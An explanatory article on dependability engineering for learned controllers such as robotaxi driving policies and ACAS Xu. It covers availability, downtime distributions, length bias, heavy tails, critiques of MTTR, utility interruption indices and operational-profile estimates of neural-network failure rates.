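# Reliability engineering for learned controllers: rare-input failures and the distribution of downtime

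## Learned controllers and the measures of dependability

Dependability engineering is the study of how often machines fail, how long they stay failed and how much harm follows. Its best-known measures are the failure rate and the percentage of time in working order. These measures and the field's other methods come largely from equipment whose parts wear out, such as pumps, relays and telephone exchanges. A learned controller is a trained model that maps observations to actions in a feedback loop with a physical or digital process, so its actions affect its later observations. Such controllers now drive taxis through city streets, and buyers and regulators will want the same measures for them as for a pump.

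Measures of dependability also apply to learned controllers, but their meaning changes. A pump can fail because a seal has worn through, whereas a learned controller fails when it meets a situation, usually an uncommon one, that it handles wrongly. It tends to keep mishandling that situation until somebody changes the model.

### Two controllers

The driving policy of a robotaxi is the obvious example of a learned controller. It is software, much of it trained on recorded driving, that turns sensor readings into steering and braking many times a second. Nobody has a list of the right actions. Traffic law and the standard of a competent driver give some guidance but leave a good deal open.

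A much smaller controller, whose intended outputs are known, comes from aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft. Its designers described an encounter by seven quantities: the intruder's distance, bearing and heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time left until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each combination, they computed scores for five advisories (carry on, or turn left or right, gently or hard) and stored them in a table. Even after heavy downsampling, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space. In simulated encounters, the network outperformed the table on most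 measures of safety and efficiency, which they attributed to the network smoothing over artefacts of the table's grid.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operational logic is still stored in certified tables and that the networks remain approximations that researchers study. The team compared five of the 45 small networks in the most widely used research set with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99 percent of states where the table's output was no action, but on only 57 to 70 percent of states where it was a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent agreement on turns for a network of their own, so the level of agreement depends heavily on which network and which states one compares.

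A language-model agent that operates software tools is a learned controller in a looser sense. It also acts in a loop, but its range of actions is open-ended and there is seldom a fixed definition of correct service.

### Fault, error, failure

The usual vocabulary for what goes wrong in a system grew out of the work of a joint committee that two professional bodies set up in 1980. The 2004 version, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A fault is a cause, such as a design mistake or a broken wire. An error is the part of the system's state that the fault has made wrong and that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the error makes the service the system delivers incorrect.

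In an invented example, a driverless vehicle moves trailers around a freight depot, and its training data held almost no empty flatbed trailers seen end-on at dusk. The resulting fault in the model's weights can lie dormant for months. One evening a driver parks a flatbed at that angle, and the fault causes an error in the vehicle's internal map, which shows free road where the trailer stands. If the vehicle was about to turn off anyway, the error disappears unnoticed, but if it drives on towards the trailer, it has failed.

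Avižienis and colleagues use "failure" for the moment when service goes wrong and "outage" for the period that follows. For a controller, that period matters more than the moment it begins, so "failure" here means the whole period during which the service departs from its specification.

### Reliability, availability and safety

Reliability is the continuity of correct service, availability is readiness for it, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A controller that drops out for one second in every hour is available 99.97 percent of the time, but it cannot finish a two-hour job without an interruption. A pump that runs for two years and then waits two months for a spare part is very reliable, but its availability is 92 percent. A yard vehicle that never leaves its shed is safe but never available. The dangerous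 combination is high availability with poor safety, as in a vehicle that works day and night without a pause but drives through an occupied pedestrian crossing once a year.

Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict. The simplest way to make a learned controller safer is to have it stop whenever it is unsure, but every stop reduces its availability.

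### Rates, demands and nines

The failure rate is the number of failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that it suits a system that actively controls something dangerous. For a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, they recommend the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when the plant needs it. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, give one failure per billion hours as the usual reading of the requirement for catastrophic failures of airliner flight controls, and one failure per ten thousand demands for some nuclear protection systems. At the airliner rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure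 over 30 years.

Two averages describe a machine that fails and recovers. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average stretch of correct service before a failure begins; if the failure rate is constant, it is one divided by that rate. The mean down time (MDT) is the average length of a failure, including the time that passes before anyone notices and the time spent waiting for help. Together they give the steady-state availability, the long-run share of required time in which the machine delivers correct service:

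A = MTTF / (MTTF + MDT)

A machine that runs for an average of 999 hours and is then down for an average of one hour has an availability of 99.9 percent. So does a machine that averages just under ten hours of running and 36 seconds of downtime. Availability depends only on these two averages, so it does not reflect the downtime distribution, which is how individual outages vary around the mean. Littlewood and Strigini identified this problem in air traffic control. They judged that a few long outages would probably be less dangerous than many short ones, and advised counting incidents as well as adding up the downtime.

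Engineers usually state availability as a number of nines. The yard vehicle works 5,000 hours a year, so a given number of nines allows it less downtime than it allows a machine that has to run around the clock.

| Availability | Minutes down in a calendar year | Minutes down in 5,000 working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,256 | 3,000 |
| 99.9% | 526 | 300 |
| 99.99% | 53 | 30 |
| 99.999% | 5.3 | 3 |
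| 99.9999% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose the depot's owner asks for 99.99 percent availability, or no more than 30 minutes of downtime a year. The vehicle makes 10 decisions a second and meets one new situation a minute, such as a trailer in an odd place, a worker walking backwards, or a puddle that reflects the floodlights. Over a year, it makes 180 million decisions and meets 300,000 new situations.

It is easy to write a very high availability requirement into a contract. The Advanced Automation System, a programme to replace the computers of American air traffic control, began with a limit on complete outages of 3 seconds a year, or about seven nines of availability. A new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to 5 minutes. Avižienis and colleagues use the episode as an example of a faulty specification, in which an unjustifiably high requirement raises development costs and can contribute to a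 project's failure.

### Where the randomness comes from

Two bearings from the same batch, under the same load, will fail at different times, and reliability theory began with that kind of variation. A trained model does not vary in this way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that a model that does not keep learning in use gives the same response whenever it receives the same input, so it is right or wrong systematically. The model also does not age, so it is no more dangerous after ten thousand hours than after ten, provided its operating environment has stayed the same.

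Software engineers have argued for decades about what a program's failure probability could be a probability of. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering, has given the same answer since the 1980s. He grants that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances return. But nobody knows which inputs will come next, or when one of the failing inputs will be among them. He argues that this uncertainty is enough to make the failures a random process, which the measures of hardware reliability can describe. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, reproduces this argument from an engineers' mailing list in order to reject it. In his view, the software either works in its context of use or it does not, an unpredictable environment does not make its execution random, and standards based on the opposite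 view waste industry's and taxpayers' money.

Tudor is right that a program is either correct or incorrect, but this distinction is not much help with learned controllers, which everyone expects to be wrong somewhere. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies tell designers to assume that perception systems built by machine learning will never be perfect. How often a controller will give wrong answers remains an open question, and depends on which inputs it receives. Littlewood and Strigini add that one cannot avoid this question by listing the failing inputs in advance, because anyone who had the list would use it to fix the fault.

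Pai writes the argument down for trained models. Let P(x) be the probability of meeting input x in use, and let w(x) be 1 if the model's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

probability of failure = the sum over all inputs x of P(x) · w(x)

The model fixes w, so the only randomness is in P, which engineers call the operational profile. Aviation has so far been closer to Tudor in practice. Its guidance sets numerical failure targets for hardware but relies on a rigorous development process for software. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components too, and he works through the example of a model that spots no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows 4 missed alerts in 10,000 flights, which he halves, assuming that an average flight meets two such signs.

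It follows from the sum that a failure rate depends on both the model and its use. If the depot takes on a customer who stores flatbeds, P changes, and the yard vehicle's failure rate can rise immediately even though the vehicle hasn't changed. The National Academies describe the same effect in medical imaging, where a system trained at a university hospital does worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients. Statistical learning achieves low overall error partly by doing worse on rare cases, so its overall error rises when those cases become more common.

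For Littlewood and Strigini, "the same input" includes the program's internal state and the timing, and no camera ever delivers the same image twice. If the flatbed's shadow falls differently on Tuesday, the vehicle may see the flatbed. A driving policy's repeated failures therefore come from a neighbourhood of similar inputs on which the model is mostly wrong, and "it will fail there again" describes a strong tendency, not a certainty. Inputs are also similar within a single minute. The vehicle makes 600 decisions in that time while looking at more or less one scene, so the decisions are likely to be right or wrong together. A tester who treats the year's 180 million decisions as independent trials will badly overrate the evidence, because the number of independent trials is closer to the 300,000 situations.

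### Three repair clocks

A learned controller can recover from a failure without repair, unlike a pump with a worn seal, which stays broken until someone fixes it. When the light changes or a driver tows the flatbed away, service is correct again after seconds or minutes, although the fault remains dormant in the controller.

Sometimes the situation does not resolve itself, and a simpler controller, a remote operator or a person on the spot has to take over. How long this takes depends more on staffing and communications than on the model. Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, blocking an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. According to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*, a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got the car moved to a nearby garage. The man who had ordered the car estimated that the blockage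 lasted a couple of minutes.

Changing the model is much slower. The National Academies describe how developers repeatedly update a system to handle vehicle types it has never encountered. They collect data on the new type, retrain the perception model, and modify the planning software to suit. The developers then have to find out whether the new version is better. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused.

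Avižienis and colleagues relate the length of an outage to the action that ends it, which is either a recovery or restart, or corrective maintenance. They note that engineers usually correct design faults offline, after service has resumed. A learned controller likewise nearly always returns to service with the fault still in it.

The clocks lead to three kinds of downtime. In a silent failure, the controller keeps acting and nothing flags that it is wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues would call this an unsignaled failure; they use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.) The failure lasts until the situation passes or somebody notices, and until then the operator's log shows the controller as working. An availability figure based on this log therefore counts silent failures as correct service.

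A machine in a safe stop has halted its task to avoid harm. It is down but not acting wrongly, and it resumes when the situation clears or help arrives.

Withdrawal is the removal of a machine, or of one of its functions, from service until the developer has changed the controller. After the Austin shooting, Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) quoted Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports as saying that a driving system that cannot cope with sirens and flashing lights should leave the road until its maker proves that it can. The 2004 taxonomy classifies an intentional halt as a shutdown, separate from the outages that failures cause, so an operator that follows it could leave a month of withdrawal out of its availability figure. If availability is a share of required time, the month counts as downtime, because the depot still needed its trailers moved.

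The number of failures the yard vehicle's 30-minute yearly allowance covers depends on how long the downtime from each one lasts. If every bad situation passes within a minute, the allowance covers 30 of them a year, or one situation in 10,000. If every one has to wait half an hour for a yard worker, it covers only one, or one situation in 300,000. If one failure leads the owner to withdraw the vehicle for a week, the 96 lost working hours use up the allowance for about 190 years.

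### The car in front of the fire engine

In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, announced that it had found a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) described cars that physically impede emergency services. The problem apparently continued. According to *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (AutoSpies, 2026), a hotel guest's video from 14 September shows an empty robotaxi facing a fire engine that is trying to turn into the hotel's driveway.

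News reports do not establish what the software was doing in any of these cases, but suppose it was working as designed. The car encounters lights and hoses that it cannot interpret. Its designers programmed it to stop when in doubt, so it stops smoothly in its lane, which the fire engine needs.

The car complied with the stopping rule. Avižienis and colleagues would still call the stop a failure, because they judge a service by the function the system is there to perform, which the written specification may describe badly. They accept that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, by its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one. That makes failures hard to count, so it is more practical to ask what the specification should have contained. A car on a public road has to serve its passenger and also meet its duties to other road users, such as leaving a clear path for fire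 engines. If the specification includes both requirements, the same two minutes are a safe stop for the passenger and a silent failure for the fire crew. The failure is silent because the controller keeps selecting the same action, staying put, at every decision step, perhaps ten times a second, and nothing in the car flags this as wrong.

The duty to others also needs a time limit. This is the tolerated duration, which is how long the process around the machine can run with wrong or missing control before harm follows. It may be hours for a car stopped on an empty street, but it is seconds for a car stopped in front of a fire engine. If the specification allows fifteen seconds in the path of an emergency vehicle, a car that stands there for two minutes is in a safe stop for the first fifteen seconds and failing for the remaining 105.

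## How long failures last, and why the average hides it

A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for two minutes can delay the crew long enough for someone to die. Sixty stops of two seconds each would delay the crew only briefly each time, but they reduce the car's availability by the same amount because they also total two minutes.

### Up times and down times

Reliability engineers model a repairable machine as working for a time U₁, being down for a time D₁, working again for a time U₂, and so on. If the up times are independent draws from one probability distribution and the down times are independent draws from another, the sequence is an alternating renewal process. "Renewal" means that earlier cycles have no influence on later ones.

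The model leads to two measures of availability. Point availability is the probability that the machine is working at time t. *Formal Availability Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2016) treats the machine as working at t if t falls between the start and the end of one of its working periods. Steady-state availability is the limit of point availability as t grows.

The steady-state value follows from simple averaging. After n cycles, the machine has worked for U₁ + … + Uₙ and has been down for D₁ + … + Dₙ. Divided by n, these totals approach the averages E[U] and E[D], so the share of time spent working approaches

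A = E[U] / (E[U] + E[D])

This is the earlier formula, with E[U] for the mean time to failure and E[D] for the mean down time.

The model suits a learned controller fairly well because the controller comes back from a failure exactly as it was, with the fault still in its weights, so each cycle starts afresh. A pump's cycle does this only if the repair leaves the pump as good as new. For the controller, U is the wait for the next situation that it mishandles. If such situations arise independently and at a steady rate, the failures form a Poisson process and U has an exponential distribution. The model no longer fits when the developer updates the controller or the depot takes on a new customer, since either event changes the averages. It also doesn't fit when failures cluster, for instance when one badly parked trailer stops the vehicle on five trips in a row.

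*Discrete time-multidimensional renewal theory and applications* (Kordalis and Trevezas, 2026) extends the model to measure time on several scales at once, such as a machine's calendar age and its accumulated use. A learned controller's use is naturally measured by the number of new situations it has encountered, but the depot's owner counts downtime in hours.

### Three vehicles with the same average

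An owner budgets by the year, and a year may contain only a few failures. Suppose that failures form a Poisson process with rate r. The total downtime over a period T then has

mean = rT · E[D]

variance = rT · E[D²]

The variance has two sources. The lengths of the failures vary, which contributes rT · Var(D). The number of failures also varies, with variance rT, and each extra failure adds E[D] on average, which contributes rT · E[D]². These add up to rT · E[D²], because Var(D) = E[D²] − E[D]². The calculation ignores that a machine cannot fail while it is already down, but this makes almost no difference at four nines. If failures bunch together, their number varies more than a Poisson count does, and the true variance is higher.

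The variance is calculated from squared durations, so long failures affect it far more than they affect the mean. A one-hour failure adds as much to the sum of durations as 60 one-minute failures, but as much to the sum of squared durations as 3,600 of them.

Suppose the yard vehicle fails 30 times a year, for about a minute on average, so its expected downtime equals its allowance of 30 minutes. Three different vehicles fit this description. On the steady vehicle, every failure lasts exactly one minute. On the half-hour vehicle, 29 failures in 30 last one second and the rest last 29.5 minutes. On the fifty-hour vehicle, nearly all failures last one second, but one in 3,000 lasts 50 working hours, perhaps because the owner withdraws the vehicle.

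| | Steady | Half-hour | Fifty-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of a failure | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1.02 minutes |
| Long-run availability | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Standard deviation of yearly downtime | 5.5 minutes | 29.5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Share of years within the 30-minute allowance | 55% | 60% | 99% |
| Mean length of the failure in progress at a random moment of downtime | 1 minute | 29 minutes | 49 hours |

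The steady vehicle's downtime varies only because the number of failures varies. In about 19 years out of 20, its downtime is between 20 and 41 minutes. The vehicle still exceeds its allowance in 45 percent of years because its average is at the limit. An owner who wants to stay within 30 minutes nearly every year needs a vehicle with a lower average.

The half-hour vehicle averages one long failure a year. In 37 percent of years it has none, and downtime totals about half a minute. In another 37 percent it has one, and downtime totals almost exactly 30 minutes, sometimes a few seconds more. In the remaining 26 percent it has two or more, and downtime totals at least 59 minutes.

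The fifty-hour vehicle has its long failure about once a century. In a typical year it is down for 30 seconds in 5,000 hours, an availability of 99.9998 percent. In the year of the long failure, its availability is 99.0 percent. Nine in ten owners who run such a vehicle for ten years never see the long failure, and they would conclude that the vehicle is much better than the four nines they asked for. If the contract only limits yearly downtime to 30 minutes, the fifty-hour vehicle meets it more often than either of the others.

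### Availability over a limited period

Interval availability is the share of a stated period, such as a year, during which the machine works. Unlike long-run availability, it varies from year to year, so it has a probability distribution. The 30-minute row of the table comes from that distribution.

Lajos Takács derived the distribution for the alternating renewal process in 1957. His result answers the question of how likely a machine is to be down for no more than x in a period t. Consider the moment when the machine has accumulated t − x of working time. If its downtime up to that moment is x or less, the moment comes before the period ends, and the downtime for the whole period cannot exceed x. So

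P(downtime in t is at most x) = the sum over n of P(n failures in t − x of working time) · P(n down times total at most x)

The first probability in each term depends only on the up times and the second only on the down times. For the steady vehicle, 30 failures fit into 30 minutes and 31 do not, so the answer is the chance of 30 failures or fewer, 55 percent. In 1986 Edmundo de Souza e Silva and Richard Gail published a way to calculate the distribution for computers with many possible states, such as those with several processors that fail and recover separately, provided a Markov chain describes the system.

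Caballé and Castro (2024), in *Assessment of the maintenance cost and analysis of availability measures*, also question long-run figures, because most systems have a finite life and a missile launcher, for example, only has to work during its mission. One measure they calculate is interval reliability, the probability that a machine works without interruption throughout a given period. For a two-hour job, interval reliability is 98.8 percent on all three yard vehicles, because it depends on how often failures begin and hardly at all on how long they last.

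In Caballé and Castro's model, a failed machine stays down until the next inspection, so the inspection schedule determines how long failures last. A silent failure in a learned controller can also last until someone checks for it. If a supervisor reviews a vehicle's recordings once a day and nothing else would reveal the failure, it may last most of a day, even if someone could have ended it quickly.

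### Length bias

Somebody who walks into the depot at a random moment of downtime will probably walk in on a long failure, because long failures take up more of the downtime. A failure that lasts 1,000 times as long is 1,000 times as likely to be the one in progress. If one weights each failure by its length, the mean becomes

E[D²] / E[D]

On the half-hour vehicle, only one failure in 30 is long, but long failures make up 98 percent of the downtime, so the weighted mean is 29 minutes. On the fifty-hour vehicle, the weighted mean is 49 hours. The weighted mean also makes the spread of yearly downtime quick to calculate, since the variance equals the expected downtime multiplied by the weighted mean.

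Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the effect in cloud computing in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*. In Brooker's example, a customer complains that outages last an hour on average, while the mean in the operator's records is under a minute. Both are right, because the operator counts each outage once and the customer runs into a long outage many times. In a second example, half of all recoveries take 30 minutes or less and one in 100 takes ten hours or more. If the durations follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), the operator's mean is just over an hour, and Brooker puts the mean that customers experience at around six hours. Six hours is the average full length of the outage a customer runs into, but the formula Brooker prints has an extra factor of two in the denominator, so it gives the average time still to wait, which is about three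 hours.

Length bias also applies to robotaxis that block streets. The longer a car blocks a street, the more drivers and ambulance crews encounter it. A company that averages over its log and a fire department that averages over its encounters could report very different durations for the same blockages without either making a mistake.

### Heavy tails

Textbooks usually assume that downtimes follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is 69 percent of the mean. *Availability Assessment of SunOS/Solaris Unix Systems* (Simache and Kaâniche, 2007) reports a much more uneven distribution, based on logs from 373 workstations and servers at a French laboratory between 1999 and 2003. Over 6,163 reboots, the median downtime was 8.1 minutes, the mean was 1.9 days and the standard deviation was 21.1 days. A moment picked at random from all this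 downtime would therefore fall in an outage that lasted, on average, nearly eight months. Some of these outages may have involved old workstations that nobody missed, so the figure probably overstates the harm to users.

In the same data, the estimated length of an outage depends heavily on when it is assumed to have started. Simache and Kaâniche first treated the last entry in a machine's main log as the start, which gave a median outage of 8.9 hours. Login records and weekly checks showed that in 79 percent of cases the machine had kept working after that entry without writing to the log. In another 11 percent, the outage had begun before the last entry. Correcting the start times cut the median to 8.1 minutes and raised the estimated availability from 89.3 to 96.3 percent. A silent failure of a learned controller is even harder to date, because the log may contain nothing unusual near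 its start.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is the power law, in which the chance that a failure lasts longer than x is proportional to x^(−α) for large x. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and so is the variance of yearly downtime. The standard deviation calculated from the records then never converges, because there is eventually another failure long enough to raise it again.

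When failure durations follow a power law, the expected remaining time grows in proportion to the time already elapsed, whereas under an exponential distribution it stays constant. If α is 1.5, a failure that has lasted an hour will last another two hours on average. For this reason, *On Polynomial Bounds of Convergence for the Availability Factor* (2015) describes a system under repair partly by how long the repair has already taken. For the heavy-tailed systems in that paper, the bounds on the gap between point availability and its long-run value shrink only as a power of time.

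The owner of a vehicle that stays broken will eventually replace it, so in practice the variance is finite. Its size depends on how long they are prepared to wait. With α at 1.5, extending the longest possible failure from a week to a month roughly doubles E[D²].

Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a post on an engineering blog, shows how heavy-tailed incident lengths can make monthly averages misleading. It compares two invented distributions of incident length, both with a mean of 15 minutes. In the Poisson distribution, most values lie close to 15, and the probability of a 100-minute incident is around 10⁻⁴⁷. In the power-law distribution, the most common length is one minute, and the probability of a 100-minute incident is around 10⁻⁵. The blogger then averaged power-law incidents in batches of 25, as a company might do every month. Although every incident came from the same distribution,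 the first 12 averages seemed to show real changes in performance, with two good months, a setback in the third, steady improvement until the eighth, and a disaster in the twelfth.

The example is extreme, because its α is about 1.04, barely enough for a finite mean. The blogger believes that real incidents follow a power law but says the post offers no evidence for it. The post cites Nassim Taleb, who writes on the statistics of extreme events. He calculated that estimating the mean of an "80/20" power law takes more than a billion times as many observations as for a normal distribution.

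A learned controller's downtimes can vary widely without following a power law. Some failures end when the scene changes, some when a person helps, and some only when the model is updated, and these take very different amounts of time. Even if each kind of recovery took a fixed time, the standard deviation of all the downtimes together would be many times their mean. Brooker similarly argues that engineers have reliable remedies for simple failures, such as the loss of a single machine, and that the long cloud outages are the ones for which the industry has no good remedy yet.

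### The dispute over mean time to repair

Software companies often judge how well they handle incidents by mean time to repair (MTTR), where the R can also stand for recovery or resolution. Štěpán Davidovič examined how well this works in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a study Google published in 2021 whose title refers to site reliability engineering, the running of large online services. He concluded that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

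Davidovič used incident records from three companies, with 798 incidents at Company A, 350 at Company B and 2,186 at Company C, according to slides from a USENIX talk. In each simulation he took two random samples of incidents, shortened every incident in one of them by 10 percent, as if the company had bought a tool that always worked, and compared the MTTRs. According to Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, which quotes the results, the MTTR was longer in the shortened sample in 38 percent of simulations for Company A, 40 percent for Company B and 20 percent for Company C. When Davidovič left the incidents unchanged, many simulations still showed a large increase or decrease in MTTR.

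A rough calculation explains these results. *Measuring Incident Duration*, an independent analysis of the same question, fits a lognormal distribution to Company B's incidents, which have a median of 67 minutes and a 95th percentile of 528. The fitted distribution has a mean of about 153 minutes and a standard deviation of nearly 300. With 50 incidents in each sample, about the smallest number in Davidovič's simulations, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard deviation of about an hour. The tool saves only 15 minutes per incident on average, so it appears to lengthen incidents about 40 percent of the time, as Davidovič found.

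Blameless, which sells incident-management software, also gives the chance of seeing an improvement of at least 15 minutes as 49, 50 and 64 percent at the three companies. Company B's figure is weaker evidence against the measurement than it seems, because the true improvement there is about 15 minutes, and even a precise measurement would exceed that only about half the time.

Later data support Davidovič on the shape of the distribution. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, found that durations were consistently skewed, with a long tail, across almost 10,000 public incidents from more than 600 organisations. According to *Measuring Incident Duration*, reports from the same incident database repeated the Google simulation and advised companies to stop using the averages. The reports also found that a lognormal distribution fits some organisations and not others. De Vesine and Luck,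 engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that using MTTR or raw incident counts for infrequent events produces "spurious insights and perverse incentives". Companies still use MTTR despite Davidovič's case against it, as Clint Byrum remarked on a Google podcast.

*Measuring Incident Duration* also recommends that companies stop using MTTR, but says they should keep recording durations. Its simulations replace the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations, so that a single long incident has much less influence. With 100 incidents before a 10 percent improvement and 100 after it, a standard statistical test detected the change only 8 percent of the time. With 4,000 on each side, it did so 96 percent of the time. The test detected a 50 percent improvement nearly every time with 100 incidents on each side. Companies can therefore detect large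 changes in their own records, and small ones if many organisations pool their data. A single yard vehicle that fails 30 times a year would take 133 years to accumulate 4,000 failures.

The geometric mean is poorly suited to limiting downtime because it gives so little weight to the rare long failures that cause most of it. It is 60 seconds for the steady vehicle, 1.3 seconds for the half-hour vehicle and almost exactly one second for the fifty-hour vehicle, so the vehicle that can be out of service for 50 hours ranks as the best of the three. The geometric mean does describe a typical failure well, and the low weight it gives to long failures makes it easier to estimate.

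The ordinary mean is still the right figure for a budget. Expected losses add up, whatever the shape of the distributions, so a designer can multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its mean duration and add the results. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, budgets for a proposed data centre in orbit in this way. For each kind of event, he multiplies the yearly rate by the computing power lost and by the mean time for which it is missing. The depot's owner could do the same with the vehicle's 30 minutes:

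| Kind of failure | Times a year | Mean duration | Minutes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene clears by itself | 25 | 12 seconds | 5 |
| A remote operator helps | 4 | 2.5 minutes | 10 |
| A yard worker walks over | 1 | 15 minutes | 15 |

The owner can use the budget to decide where to spend money. Halving the yard worker's response time would save 7.5 minutes a year, more than eliminating all 25 brief failures would. Using the mean this way is consistent with Davidovič's results, because he tested whether observed averages reveal a change, and a budget requires only the expected value.

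The owner still has to estimate that expected value, and ten years of records would mislead nine in ten owners of the vehicle with the fifty-hour failure. They would calculate a mean of one second and budget for half a minute of downtime a year, when the correct figure is half an hour. For events that disable a large part of the data centre at once, Turyshev asks designers to specify the rate, the share of capacity affected, the duration and the state of recovery together.

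### Counting interruptions as well as minutes

For years, Microsoft tracked the total downtime of customers' virtual machines on Azure, its cloud service. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison*, give two reasons for changing the measure. The total grew as the service grew, even if the machines were no less reliable. And a fault that caused many brief reboots added little to the total, even though it badly affected customers who were running games.

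Azure's replacement metric counts interruptions per 100 machine-years of running time. Pandey and colleagues considered including downtime but left it out, because the rate would then improve if Azure left broken machines down for longer. If a machine runs for 100 hours between failures and each repair takes one hour, it fails once every 101 hours. If each repair took 100 hours, it would fail once every 200 hours, and its failure rate would appear to have almost halved.

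This solves the gaming problem, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how long interruptions last. All three yard vehicles have the same rate, 3,000 interruptions per 100 vehicle-years.

Electricity companies usually report frequency and duration together. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions the average customer has in a year, and the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the number of minutes the average customer is without power. Suppose a company with 1,000 customers has two power cuts in a year, one affecting 100 customers for two hours and the other affecting 500 customers for ten minutes. Its SAIFI is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6 interruptions per customer. Its SAIDI is (12,000 + 5,000) / 1,000, or 17 minutes. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives the average length of an interruption, about 28 minutes.

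With the two indices, Azure's gamers could have distinguished a few long outages from many short reboots. But the indices cannot distinguish the three yard vehicles over the long run, because both are averages and each vehicle averages 30 interruptions and about 30 minutes of downtime a year.

The rules for calculating the indices can also hide both vehicles' failures. IEEE 1366, the standard that American utilities follow, counts only interruptions of more than five minutes towards SAIFI and SAIDI, so the steady vehicle scores zero on both although it stops working 30 times a year. The standard also lets a utility report exceptionally bad days separately, so that one hurricane does not dominate its ordinary figures. The fifty-hour vehicle's one long failure would probably be reported this way, leaving its ordinary figures at zero too. Brooker similarly objects to trimmed averages of recovery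 time because they discard the long outages that dominate what customers experience.

Five minutes is a sensible threshold for a household, because food in the fridge stays cold for much longer than that. A vehicle's threshold should be the longest failure it can tolerate. If that is fifteen seconds, as in the fire-engine example, the steady vehicle fails for longer than that 30 times a year, the half-hour vehicle once a year and the fifty-hour vehicle once a century.

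## Rare inputs and where the errors concentrate

The steady, half-hour and fifty-hour vehicles each fail 30 times a year, or in one of every 10,000 new situations. To reduce failures, an owner needs to know which situations cause them. Nearly all of a learned controller's failures can come from a class of inputs that makes up a thousandth of its work, even when the controller is almost perfect on ordinary inputs.

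### The operational profile

In 1993, the software engineer John Musa described the operational profile, which is the distribution P(x) of inputs in Pai's sum. For a telephone exchange, the profile can be a table listing each kind of call and its share of the traffic. A camera can produce too many different images to list, so for most learned controllers the profile has to be a density over a continuous space.

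Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the failure probability of a neural network that classifies its inputs as

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

This is Pai's sum for continuous inputs. The density Op(x) replaces P(x), and I(x) replaces w(x), where I(x) is 1 if the input x is misclassified and 0 otherwise.

Neither term in the formula is known. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that nobody can fully characterise the profile of a task as complex as driving, so any failure rate for it is an approximation. He adds that a model is more likely to fail on some inputs than on others. A pass rate is therefore a poor guide unless the test inputs both represent real use and can expose the model's weaknesses. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering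 conditions" for inputs that reveal them.

### Adding up failures cell by cell

Zhao and colleagues estimate the integral by dividing the input space into small cells. They rely on the observation that, in image collections, two images with different correct labels are never very close together. If the cells are smaller than the minimum distance between such images, every input in a cell has the same correct label. They then estimate each cell's share of the profile by smoothing the data collected so far, draw random inputs from the cell, and count how many the network gets wrong. To get the failure probability, they multiply each cell's share by its error rate and add up the results.

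The method makes six assumptions. The data must be a random sample from the profile, but developers often balance their training data so that every category is well represented. There must be a gap between labels, and the data must be good enough to estimate it. All inputs in a cell must share one correct label and be uniformly distributed. The estimates for different cells must be independent.

The remaining assumption is that the network does better than chance everywhere, including in empty cells, where nobody has yet observed an input. These cells have no labelled example to supply the correct answer, so Zhao and colleagues take a vote among the network's own answers to random inputs from the cell. If the yard vehicle consistently mistakes an end-on flatbed at dusk for open road, and nobody has collected such an image, "open road" wins the vote and is treated as the correct answer, so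 the cell's estimated error rate is near zero. Zhao and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong where such regions exist, and suggest finding them and paying people to label them.

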